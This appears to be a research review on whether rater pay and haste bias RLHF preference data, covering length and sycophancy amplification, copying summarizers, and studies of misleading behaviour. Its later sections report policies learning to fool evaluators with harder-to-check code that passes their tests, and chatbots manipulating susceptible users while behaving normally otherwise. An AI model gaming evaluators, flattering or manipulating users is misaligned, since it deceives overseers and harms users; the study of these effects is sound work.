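AI judges can also be more easily swayed than people. When human workers had marked both answers in a PARIKSHA comparison as containing invented facts, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, and the people did so 53% of the time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared an AI judge with seven students who read 60 pairs of short stories. The judge scored the story from the newer "reasoning" model higher in 59 pairs, while the students gave the reasoning model's stories 55% of their votes. The judge also tended to rate stories with shorter sentences as more engaging, with a correlation of −0.70 between engagement score and sentence length.

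Experience and extra time don't obviously help either. *JudgmentBench* finds that preferences have an advantage over rubric scores across annotators with different levels of experience. In Wen and colleagues' earlier experiment, a policy gained six points of approval even when its reward model came from people who had judged without a time limit. These comparisons suggest that long, polished and confident answers appeal to almost any judge, and that a vendor could double its pay without changing much.

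However, none of the comparison groups quite fits the argument. Visitors to a public site have no employer, but they also earn nothing by reading to the end. Like raters on a piece rate, they can save time by skimming, and nobody checks whether they do. *compar:IA* (2026), the site's own description of its data, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting. Unpaid voters therefore show that people can favour these cues without a piece rate, but not that careful readers would favour them as much.

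One result from Compar:IA fits the idea that reading matters. Among votes cast after several exchanges, the advantage of bold text nearly vanished, falling from 53.7% to 50.8% by the same conversion. The advantage of varied vocabulary, which voters can notice only by reading, hardly changed. But visitors chose whether to continue the conversation, and those who did may have asked different questions. Zilinskas and colleagues also caution that the number of exchanges doesn't measure how carefully someone read.

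AI judges are a weak control group because developers train them on human writing and often on human preferences. A judge may have learned to prefer length from hurried raters, whose influence the comparison is meant to help rule out. Judges also vary in this preference. Skywork, the only one of the four in the citation study trained specifically as a reward model, had a negligible one.

Comparing crowd workers with experts doesn't isolate the effect of pay. Hosking and his co-authors found many errors that crowd workers missed, but they probably knew more, cared more and took longer. Any of these could explain the gap without a difference in pay.

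### Surge AI's case against unpaid voters

Surge AI's *LMArena is a cancer on AI* criticises LMArena for relying on unpaid volunteers without quality control, and for rewarding length, formatting and emotive language over correctness. Surge likens this to judging doctors by which one the average Internet user would vote for "after 2 seconds of listening". Surge sells ratings from people it pays and screens, so it gains if developers stop trusting ratings from unpaid volunteers. The two-second figure is rhetorical, not a measurement of how long voters take.

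The Compar:IA results give the criticism some support, but they don't establish that the voters are wrong. Adjusting the French rankings for formatting didn't bring them closer to independent tests of ability. Their correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, went from 0.72 to 0.70, well within the margin of error. If formatting were purely a distraction, removing its influence should have raised the correlation, although only 38 models appeared in both rankings.

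Surge's argument also counts against blaming piece rates alone. If volunteers are swayed by length and formatting because nobody checks their work, then the problem is the lack of checking, which also affects paid raters whenever their vendor can't tell careful reading from skimming.

### Three claims about pay

"Pay causes surface bias" can mean that pay creates the bias, so raters with no reason to hurry wouldn't show it, or that pay enlarges a preference people already have. The opposing claim is that raters would favour the same cues to the same extent under any pay scheme.

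The first claim looks wrong for length and formatting, since volunteers favour both. It is still unclear which of the other two is right. The volunteer data and the paid-rater data cover different languages, models, questions and interfaces, so we can learn little about pay by comparing the size of the bias across them. PreferRead used the right task and recorded reading directly, but it paid everyone the same.

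A better comparison would randomly assign raters from one pool to a piece rate or an hourly wage with no time target, and give both groups the same instructions and the same pairs of answers. Some pairs would contain identical information, with one answer padded, set in bold or worded more confidently. The results would separate the claims:

| If pay... | Hourly raters choosing the padded answer | Piece-rate raters choosing it |
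|---|---|---|
| creates the bias | 50% | 60% |
| enlarges it | 55% | 60% |
| is irrelevant | 60% | 60% |

Raters who became careless at random would stay near 50% on these pairs, so the test would distinguish random error from reliance on a cue. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that public sites run a similar experiment by randomly varying the formatting of identical content, though it would not vary pay. Some preference for bold text or a fuller explanation may be reasonable, so the difference between the two groups matters more than either group's distance from 50%.

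Reliably distinguishing 55% from 60% would take about 1,500 independent judgments per group. The experiment would need more than that because choices made by the same rater tend to be similar, but this is a small number by the standards of commercial rating. Recording some raters' mouse movements, as de Langis and colleagues did, could show whether the piece-rate group also read less. Comparing them with unrecorded raters would show whether being watched changed their choices. The experiment would need to run for weeks to give raters time to learn what the vendor fails to check.

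## Random carelessness and shared bias

Raters at two vendors could skim equally often but produce data of very different value if one group guesses at random when skimming and the other picks the longer answer. Collecting more labels averages out the random guesses, but it only gives the reward model a more precise estimate of the second group's preference for length.

### Guessing compared with following a cue

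Take an invented set of pairs in which the worse answer carries a cue, such as padding. Careful raters pick the better answer 80% of the time. Suppose a share s of the labels come from people who aren't reading and flip a coin. The better answer then wins

0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × s = 0.8 − 0.3s

of the labels, which keeps it ahead for any s below 1. Even if nine labels in ten are coin flips, it wins 53%.

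Now suppose the careless labels follow the cue 80% of the time, so that they go to the better answer only 20% of the time. It wins

0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s = 0.8 − 0.6s

and loses once s passes one half. Buying more labels per pair and taking a majority vote helps in the first case and hurts in the second. With s at 0.6, the better answer wins this often:

| Raters voting on each pair | Careless labels are coin flips | Careless labels follow the cue |
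|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 44% |
| 3 | 68% | 41% |
| 25 | 89% | 27% |
| 101 | 99% | 11% |

The threshold of one half depends on how reliably careless raters follow the cue. If they followed it 60% of the time, the better answer would stay ahead until 75% of the labels were careless. If they always followed it, the better answer would lose its lead at 37.5%.

*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) found the same contrast by simulating people labelling data for a classifier. Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added errors, trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the rest. With random errors, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the flawed ones, because it had learned the real relationship and the mistakes had no pattern to learn. When the simulated labeller overused one label, the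 network also learned to overuse it.

In a more recent simulation, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained models to predict people's ratings from the scores of several AI judges. The models still explained over half the variation in ratings when 30% of the simulated raters made random errors of up to three points. The models performed poorly when raters consistently scored up to two points too high or too low, even though those errors were smaller.

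A developer who knows how often raters guess can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If raters reverse a known share ε of labels at random, the corrected loss is

[ (1 − ε) × loss(label as recorded) − ε × loss(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

A rater who flips a coin disagrees with a careful rater half the time, so s = 0.6 means ε = 0.3. Correcting for this error turns the observed win rate of 62% into (0.62 − 0.3)/0.4 = 80%, the careful raters' figure. If the careless raters had followed the cue instead, the observed rate would have been 44%, and the same correction would have lowered it to 35%, further from 80%. A developer who wrongly assumed the errors were random would therefore make the data worse.

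Guessing still increases the number of labels a developer needs to establish which answer is ahead. At s = 0.6, the developer needs roughly nine times as many. Guessing can also distort training if raters do it more on some tasks than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so a single error rate doesn't describe a whole dataset. Under a five-minute timer, raters might judge short answers well and guess on long ones. The reward model would then score good short answers well above bad ones, but good long answers only slightly above bad ones, and the policy would gain little from making its long answers accurate.

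### How training enlarges a small lean

A policy can start to exploit padding well before half the labels follow it. Take pairs of equally good answers, one of them padded. Careful raters split evenly. If 30% of labels are careless and follow the cue 80% of the time, the padded answer wins

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 59%

of the labels. By the Bradley–Terry formula, padding is then worth log(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36 points of reward. If the careless labels were coin flips, it would be worth nothing.

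The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

As before, π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight on the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so a reward gap of Δr multiplies the odds between the two answers by exp(Δr/β). With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.36 multiplies the odds by about 38. If 10% of the starting model's answers are padded, the odds of padding are 1 to 9. Training raises them to about 4.2 to 1, so 81% of answers are padded.

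The amplification comes from dividing by β. With β at 1, training would multiply the odds only by the raters' own odds of 59 to 41. The table shows how common padding becomes, from a start of 10%, under lighter and heavier penalties:

| Careless labels | Padded answer wins | Padding at β = 1 | Padding at β = 0.2 | Padding at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 11% | 17% | 27% |
| 20% | 56% | 12% | 27% | 55% |
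| 30% | 59% | 14% | 41% | 81% |

These figures assume that the reward model reproduces the raters' choice probabilities exactly, that padding earns the same bonus on every prompt and is unrelated to anything else that affects reward, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training may stop well short of the optimum. Developers can also rescale rewards, so a weight of 0.1 can have different effects in different systems. The calculation shows that a lean of nine percentage points among raters can produce a much larger change in a policy, but it doesn't predict the size of that change in any particular model.

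With 30% careless labels, training would make the policy both more accurate and more padded. A better plain answer still beats a worse padded one in 62% of labels, and training multiplies its odds against the padded one by about 130. With 60% careless labels, training instead multiplies the odds of the worse, padded answer by about 11.

### When rater bias makes a policy more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same formula to answers that endorse a user's false belief. For any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, training changes its frequency by

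p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is how often the starting model shows the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among answers that do and don't show it. (Their own β is the inverse of the penalty weight used here.) In the padding example, p is 0.1, m₁ is 38 and m₀ is 1, which gives the rise of 71 percentage points.

Sycophancy therefore increases when m₁ is larger than m₀, but only slightly if the starting model almost never endorses the false belief. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers, so under a light penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make a policy more sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average. When the penalty is so heavy that the policy barely moves, sycophancy increases only when agreeing answers have the higher mean reward.

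To connect that reward to raters, Shapira and his co-authors consider pairs of answers, one agreeing and one correcting. For each pair, they take the log odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer, then average across pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers receive a higher reward on average whenever that average is positive.

A mild preference for agreement on most pairs isn't enough to make a policy more sycophantic. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 55% of labels on nine pairs and 10% on a tenth, where raters clearly saw the error. It wins nine of the ten pairs and just over half of all labels, but its log odds average −0.04, so a little training would make the policy slightly less sycophantic. If hurried raters missed the error more often and the agreeing answer's share on the tenth pair rose to 20%, the average would become positive and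 training would make the policy more sycophantic. Haste could therefore increase sycophancy by causing raters to miss errors, even if no rater became fonder of agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how reward affects behaviour on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where reward favoured agreement and less common on the others.

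That is good evidence that the reward gap predicts which way a model will move. The experiment doesn't show where the gap came from, because it didn't measure how the raters behind those reward models had worked. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement: a supportive answer can feel kinder, and some raters share the user's misconception. They conjecture that, if the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Extra time would help a rater who shares the misconception only if they used it to look up something they already believed.

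The formula also gives the smallest correction that stops training from increasing the behaviour. In the padding example, the correction is to subtract 0.36 points from every padded answer. To apply the correction to sycophancy, the developer needs an automatic way to detect agreement with a false belief, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Inconsistent raters and flipped harm ratings

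Researchers have also tried to find out which kind of error real ratings contain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't reflect a stable preference. They report that leaving out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts.

The ratings came from the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people from Prolific each scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They judged requests to a chatbot and did not compare answers. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the spread of each person's ratings on a theme, such as self-harm, with the spread of random sets of that person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five raters, took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50, and compared the results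 from the full pool with those from the more consistent half.

The 18.6% figure is probably too high. According to the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 classifications (11.3%) changed when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and another 11 changed when only the less consistent half voted. The 18.6% figure may combine the two, which total 18.7%, but only the first measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators.

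The less consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. But random answers could produce a similar gap on a scale with fixed ends. Someone who picks numbers at random between 0 and 100 will average 50, so if careful raters average 65, guessing alone creates a 15-point difference. A lower average is therefore weak evidence of a shared bias unless researchers can rule out guessing.

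The measure may also count careful raters as inconsistent. Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful, so a rater who reads closely should give very different scores within one theme. A rater who gives every prompt that mentions self-harm an 80, without noticing anything else about it, will look more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, but raters in Hosking's experiment passed such a check while missing most factual errors.

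Random error is easier to see when someone rates the same thing more than once. In another dataset, PRISM, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which looks like noise. Inconsistency could be more serious when it comes from a prompt's wording. One PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. If most raters reacted to the wording in the same way, a reward model would learn to treat the wording itself as harm. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points, but that figure includes differences in both directions, which might cancel out.

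Ghafouri and colleagues show that the choice of raters can change a majority label, but not that inconsistency caused the change or that the filtered labels were more accurate. They leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

### A hypothesis about raters' working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that working conditions could push many raters in the same direction. They hypothesize that raters under sustained distress come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They propose a test but have no results yet. They also acknowledge that most public evidence of distress comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less about people who compare answers.

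Their model helps clarify what makes a bias shared. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in the distressed state, and that state raises the chance of choosing a validating answer by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an even split becomes 53% in favor of the validating answer. In the padding table, a lean of that size raised the share of answers containing a cue from 10% to 27% at a penalty weight of 0.1.

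Averaging does not remove this shift, even if the raters work independently. If a timer pushes them toward the same cue, the bias will therefore reach the reward model. Correlation between raters is a separate problem that makes their labels less informative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. If hurried raters also share a vendor and a schedule, a developer will find it harder to estimate the bias from their labels.

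The hypothesis leads to five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with the amount of distressing content they have seen, but only someone with the companies' private records on individual raters could check it. The others concern the models that such raters train:

- They should be most validating in reply to prompts about distress or loneliness.
- They should differ most from models trained by other groups of raters on those same prompts.
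- They should offer more validation relative to advice.
- They should refuse less often on borderline prompts, such as those mentioning suicidal thoughts.

A planned pilot would collect replies to 200 prompts from three versions of Tulu 3, an open model. It would test whether the proposed measurements of emotional style are reliable and can distinguish the versions. It could not show that raters' distress caused any difference, because the versions come from successive stages of training and the pilot has no data on raters' working conditions.

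The same approach could test the effect of pace, and vendors may already have the necessary records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for changes in raters' choices within a work session. If time pressure makes raters rely on length, they should choose the longer of two similar answers more often as a quota deadline approaches. A vendor would need to assign pairs at random, since raters may otherwise save long comparisons for the end of a shift.

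### Why high agreement can't rule out shared bias

If each rater picks the better answer with probability p, two independent raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². In the first example, where the worse answer carries the cue, agreement changes like this as more labels follow it:

| Labels that follow the cue | Better answer wins | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 68% |
| 25% | 65% | 55% |
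| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 35% | 55% |
| 100% | 20% | 68% |

Raters who all follow the cue agree as often as raters who all read carefully, but they usually choose the opposite answer. A vendor that tracked agreement would see it fall as the first raters began to skim, then recover as the last careful ones left. On pairs of equally good answers, agreement would rise from 50% to 68% as skimming spread, without falling first.

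Statisticians distinguish reliability, which is whether repeated measurements match, from validity, which is whether they measure the right thing. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) gives the example of measuring height with bathroom scales. Weighing people repeatedly makes the result more reliable, but weight remains a poor measure of height, even though taller people tend to weigh more. Similarly, response length tends to increase with quality but is not a good measure of it.

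Surge AI warns about agreement scores in *The Pitfalls of Inter-Rater Reliability in Data Labeling and Machine Learning*, though according to Sacra it tracks them itself. Its example is a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, looks at Annie, who looks at an unmarried person. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes whether or not Annie is married, but a rater who gives up because her marital status is missing will say that nobody can tell. If most raters do this, they will agree on the wrong answer.

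A stricter agreement threshold doesn't solve the problem. Researchers in computational linguistics have often treated a kappa of 0.8 as proof that labels are good enough. In Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, a labeller who overused one label could make a classifier look better than it was even when kappa was above 0.8, if the real pattern in the data was weak. Artstein points out in a chapter on agreement that an overall figure can also hide differences between annotators and between items. For example, raters who agree on 95% of pairs with an obvious error and 65% of pairs with a subtle one will average 80% agreement if the two kinds are equally common.

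Testing a reward model on new labels from the same workforce also fails to reveal a shared bias. If the raters favor longer answers, a model that has learned to reward padding will score better than one that prefers the accurate answer. Asking raters to judge the same pair twice doesn't help much either, because someone who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice both times.

Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in disagreements between annotators. With preference ratings, a developer could check whether the faster of two disagreeing raters tends to have chosen the longer answer. This could reveal a bias that hurried raters have and others don't. If all raters work under the same timer and rely on length to the same degree, their disagreements won't reveal this bias.

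## What trained models have learned from their raters

A bias that raters share may show most clearly in the model they train. In an early OpenAI project, the trained model's summaries led the researchers to suspect that their raters had found a quick way to choose.

### Summaries that copied the source

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Freelancers working through Scale AI saw a text with four possible summaries and picked the best. After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

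Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the text, which beat the trained model in 55% of Reddit comparisons and 60% of news comparisons.

One of two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. They checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying model made no unsupported claims in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had learned to imitate human summaries. The instructions told raters to penalize information that wasn't in the source but didn't mention copying, so a rater who read every word could reasonably have chosen the copied sentences.

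The second explanation is haste. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that accuracy could explain why raters also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. They pointed out that copying is very easy to check, so "labelers who check primarily for copying can work quickly". A rater can quickly match a sentence to the source without judging whether the sentence is important.

The project needed labels with "very fast turnaround" because the policy was changing while the raters worked and the researchers kept retraining the reward model on new choices. The researchers don't report how the freelancers were paid or how long each comparison took. Fast turnaround doesn't prove that any one rater had to hurry, since a vendor can return labels quickly by putting more people on shift.

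Collecting labels during training weakened the checks on raters. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's choices might already have gone into the reward model. Scale also mixed in test questions whose answers trusted raters had agreed on, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. The test summaries came from the original model, so they became easier to recognise as the policy learned to write differently. A freelancer could then have read the test questions carefully and skimmed everything else, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

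The raters may have shared a shortcut, judging by how often they agreed. On a sample of Reddit comparisons, where random choices would match 25% of the time, two researchers agreed 61% of the time and two raters 46%, but a researcher and a rater only 38%. (The paper's main text gives 46% for researchers and raters, apparently taken from the wrong row of the appendix.) If the raters' mistakes had been random, raters should have agreed with the more consistent researchers at least as often as with one another.

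This evidence is weak because the sample had only 100 comparisons and the 38% has a margin of five points either way. The same vendor's raters showed the opposite pattern on another task, picking the happiest continuation of a story, where they agreed with researchers 44% of the time and with one another 38%. The continuations were only about a sentence long, so raters had little to skim.

### Hourly pay and everything else that changed

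A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), a team with many of the same members, tried to fix the problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed, and trained them on paid time. They also explained their own choices to raters, answered questions in a shared chat room and sometimes talked through disagreements on video calls. Before seeing a post, raters had to write down what they took each summary to mean, which made it hard to choose without reading.

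The work was somewhat hurried. To stay on the project after training, raters had to meet a minimum speed as well as a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers. The team also usually collected one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible.

The new models did not turn into copiers. On Reddit posts, 46% of the word pairs in the larger model's summaries matched the post in sequence, against 49% before training on preferences. The smaller model's share rose slightly, from 49% to 53%. It would be easy to credit the hourly wage, but most of the project had changed:

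| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Not reported | Hourly wage |
| Recruitment | Scale AI | Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge |
| Guidance | Short instructions and about 100 examples | Detailed instructions, paid training and regular feedback |
| Task | Pick the best of four summaries | Interpret each summary in writing, then compare two |
| Collection | Continuous, while the policy trained | Large batches between rounds of training |
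| Policy | GPT-2, with 774 million parameters | GPT-3-style models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point | No training on human summaries | First trained to imitate human summaries |
| Training texts | Reddit posts and news | Reddit posts from selected forums |
| Summary length | Up to 75 tokens | Up to 48 tokens |
| Value network, which predicts the reward during training | Shared with the policy | Separate from the policy |

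The starting model alone could account for much of the difference. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a version that first learned to imitate human summaries. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, even though it learned from the same kind of hurried labelling. The amplification formula may explain this, since it implies that training adds little of a behaviour that the starting model rarely shows.

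That version was also far less accurate: 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries were free of unsupported claims. Raters preferred the copying model in 80% of Reddit comparisons between the two. For a model as weak as GPT-2, copying may have been the better policy. A stronger model can paraphrase without making things up, so raters in 2020 could reward accuracy without rewarding copying.

### From shared mistakes to random ones

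The raters' agreement with researchers is better evidence that the raters themselves had changed. Stiennon and colleagues report 77% agreement on the comparisons that researchers had labelled most often, and an estimated 73% across the training data. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 38% from 2019, because raters now chose between two summaries and random choices would match half the time.

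A rough way to correct for chance is to divide the agreement above chance for each pair of people by the highest possible agreement above chance. For the 2019 raters and researchers, this gives (38 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 17%.

| Who agreed with whom | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 48% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 17% | 54% |

The researchers found the two tasks about equally hard by this measure, while the raters went from far below the researchers' level to roughly matching it. Using the 73% estimate for the whole training set instead would give 46%, still a large improvement.

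The pattern of mistakes changed too. On the most heavily checked comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 78% of the time but with one another only 69% of the time, whereas in 2019 they had agreed with one another more often than with researchers. Pooling several raters' choices raised agreement with researchers to 84%, which suggests that most of the remaining errors were random.

The raters could still have shared a bias that the researchers also had, because the team had trained them to agree with the researchers and dismissed those who did worst. But they no longer seemed to share a shortcut that the researchers rejected. Hourly pay may have contributed, along with training, feedback and having to write an interpretation. The study can't separate their effects, and a vendor that copied only the hourly wage might get little of the benefit.

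### When careful raters also preferred copying

On news articles, the hourly raters scored summaries much like the hurried freelancers did. They gave an article's first three sentences an average of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues reviewed 143 of the judgments to check whether this was a mistake.

In 20 cases, a rater had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher than the human summary. Of those 20 summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Raters never saw the headline, so they judged that a point was missing or made up, and the researchers found their judgments reasonable.

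The copied sentences were also about 50% longer. Adjusting for length lowered their average score to 5.68 and their lead to only 0.14 points. Longer summaries cover more of an article, so the effect of length could reflect better coverage as much as a preference for length itself.

The 84% preference for copied text on news in 2019 is therefore poor evidence of skimming, because attentive raters also had good reasons to prefer copied text. The Reddit result is harder to explain this way, because Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did badly with their raters on Reddit posts. But they had also removed human summaries shorter than 24 tokens, after finding that the very short ones were usually poor. Some of the 2019 raters' dislike of human summaries may have been a fair response to bad ones.

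### Cues that a reward model adds by itself

Careful rating didn't remove every surface cue. The 2020 team asked raters to improve existing summaries, then had other raters compare the old and new versions. When the improvement made a summary longer, these raters and the larger reward model both picked the new version 89% of the time. When it made a summary shorter, the raters picked it 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%. (The main text puts the reward model's figure at 63%.)

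The reward model had learned a stronger preference for longer responses than the raters showed on the same pairs, and better working conditions for raters would not necessarily remove that difference.

Another cue apparently came from judgments that were correct. The researchers took human summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the version with the irrelevant question higher 66% of the time. Roughly two-thirds of the training posts were about relationships, and many of them asked for advice, so the question would often have belonged in the summary. Raters could have been right every time they rewarded it, and the reward model could still have learned to reward it in the wrong place. (The larger model made this mistake 25% of the time.)

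Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies harder against an early version of the reward model by relaxing the penalty for moving away from the starting model. As they relaxed it further, raters at first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the raters' preferences. The policy had exploited the reward model without fooling the raters. This problem is easier to fix than a policy exploiting a bias that raters share, because raters who dislike the new summaries can mark them down in the next batch of comparisons, whereas a shared bias will affect that batch too.

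### Programs that passed the raters' tests

Wen and colleagues measured whether a policy fools both people and the reward model. Their main measure was the false positive rate, which is how often evaluators accepted a wrong output. To keep the comparison fair, they counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
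|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story; judgments made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a story; votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming; two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rates rose by 24.1 and 23.5 percentage points on questions and 18.3 points on code. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

The evaluators also had a financial reason to answer correctly. On questions, they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. On code, a judgment made with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. Guessing on questions would have paid an average of $2.25 per task, so evaluators could also have earned more by working faster, as long as more tasks were available. Yet they used the whole three minutes on questions, both before and after the model was trained. On code, they spent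 an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

So evaluators became easier to fool without putting in less effort. This supports the idea that training can make a model's mistakes harder to catch, and counts against the explanation that raters paid by the task stop trying. The accuracy bonus and the study's small size may have kept the evaluators' effort up, though, and a vendor's ordinary terms would not.

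The programming task comes closest to showing how raters' habits shape a model. The training reward copied evaluators' habit of running only a few simple tests. Wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test before training, but afterward they often passed all three to five, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full test suite and the original model's passed 58%, but only the original model's program failed the evaluator's tests.

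The programs had also become harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that can be checked separately) and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, and the policy had learned to pass those tests. The policy also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

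As a check, Wen and colleagues trained a policy using the correct answers as the reward, instead of a reward that imitated raters. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong outputs misled people much less often. Flaws in the imitated reward therefore seem to have caused the misleading behaviour, rather than further training alone.

Time pressure may not have caused the simple tests, because programmers given an hour might have written the same few out of habit. Also, only ten students evaluated the code. Nine made more errors after the model was trained, but the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

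### A failed replication

The question-answering results have a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found that the policy and the reward model were missing most of the information they needed.

The code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86% to 88% no longer contained enough to answer the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. In the replication, policies trained this way gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

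Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. With the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original study. When they hid the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. It didn't fall as the reward rose, though, so the missing story may not fully explain the original result.

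The replication didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining 28% of wrong answers were. A policy can become more accurate while its wrong answers become more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues also tested only one of the two reward models for questions, and they didn't retrain the programming model. They found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

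Wen and colleagues reply there that they hid the story deliberately, because people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer and they wanted a reward model with the same weakness. Their paper doesn't mention the choice, and critics could fairly object that a rater with three minutes reads some of the story, while this reward model was given none of it. Still, if the reply is right, the experiment was an extreme version of skimming, in which the judge saw only the answer.

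On that interpretation, the replication comes closest to testing how much a judge's reading matters. Training improved accuracy by 23 points when the policy and the judge could both see the full story, and hardly at all when neither could. This doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's reading, because a policy that can't see the story can't learn to answer correctly however carefully the judge reads. Giving the policy the whole story and showing the judge a tenth, a half or all of it would separate the two effects.

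Wen's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the people who made the untimed judgments hadn't seen the whole story either. They had other help, but the reward model trained on their judgments did not. The 24.1-point rise is therefore weak evidence that a policy can exploit people who have unlimited time to read. It may show only that a policy can exploit a judge with nothing to check against.

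### Feedback from users

Some of the clearest evidence of exploitation comes from research on user feedback, which involves no pay or speed targets. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from users simulated by another language model. Even when only 2% of the users would reward manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else.

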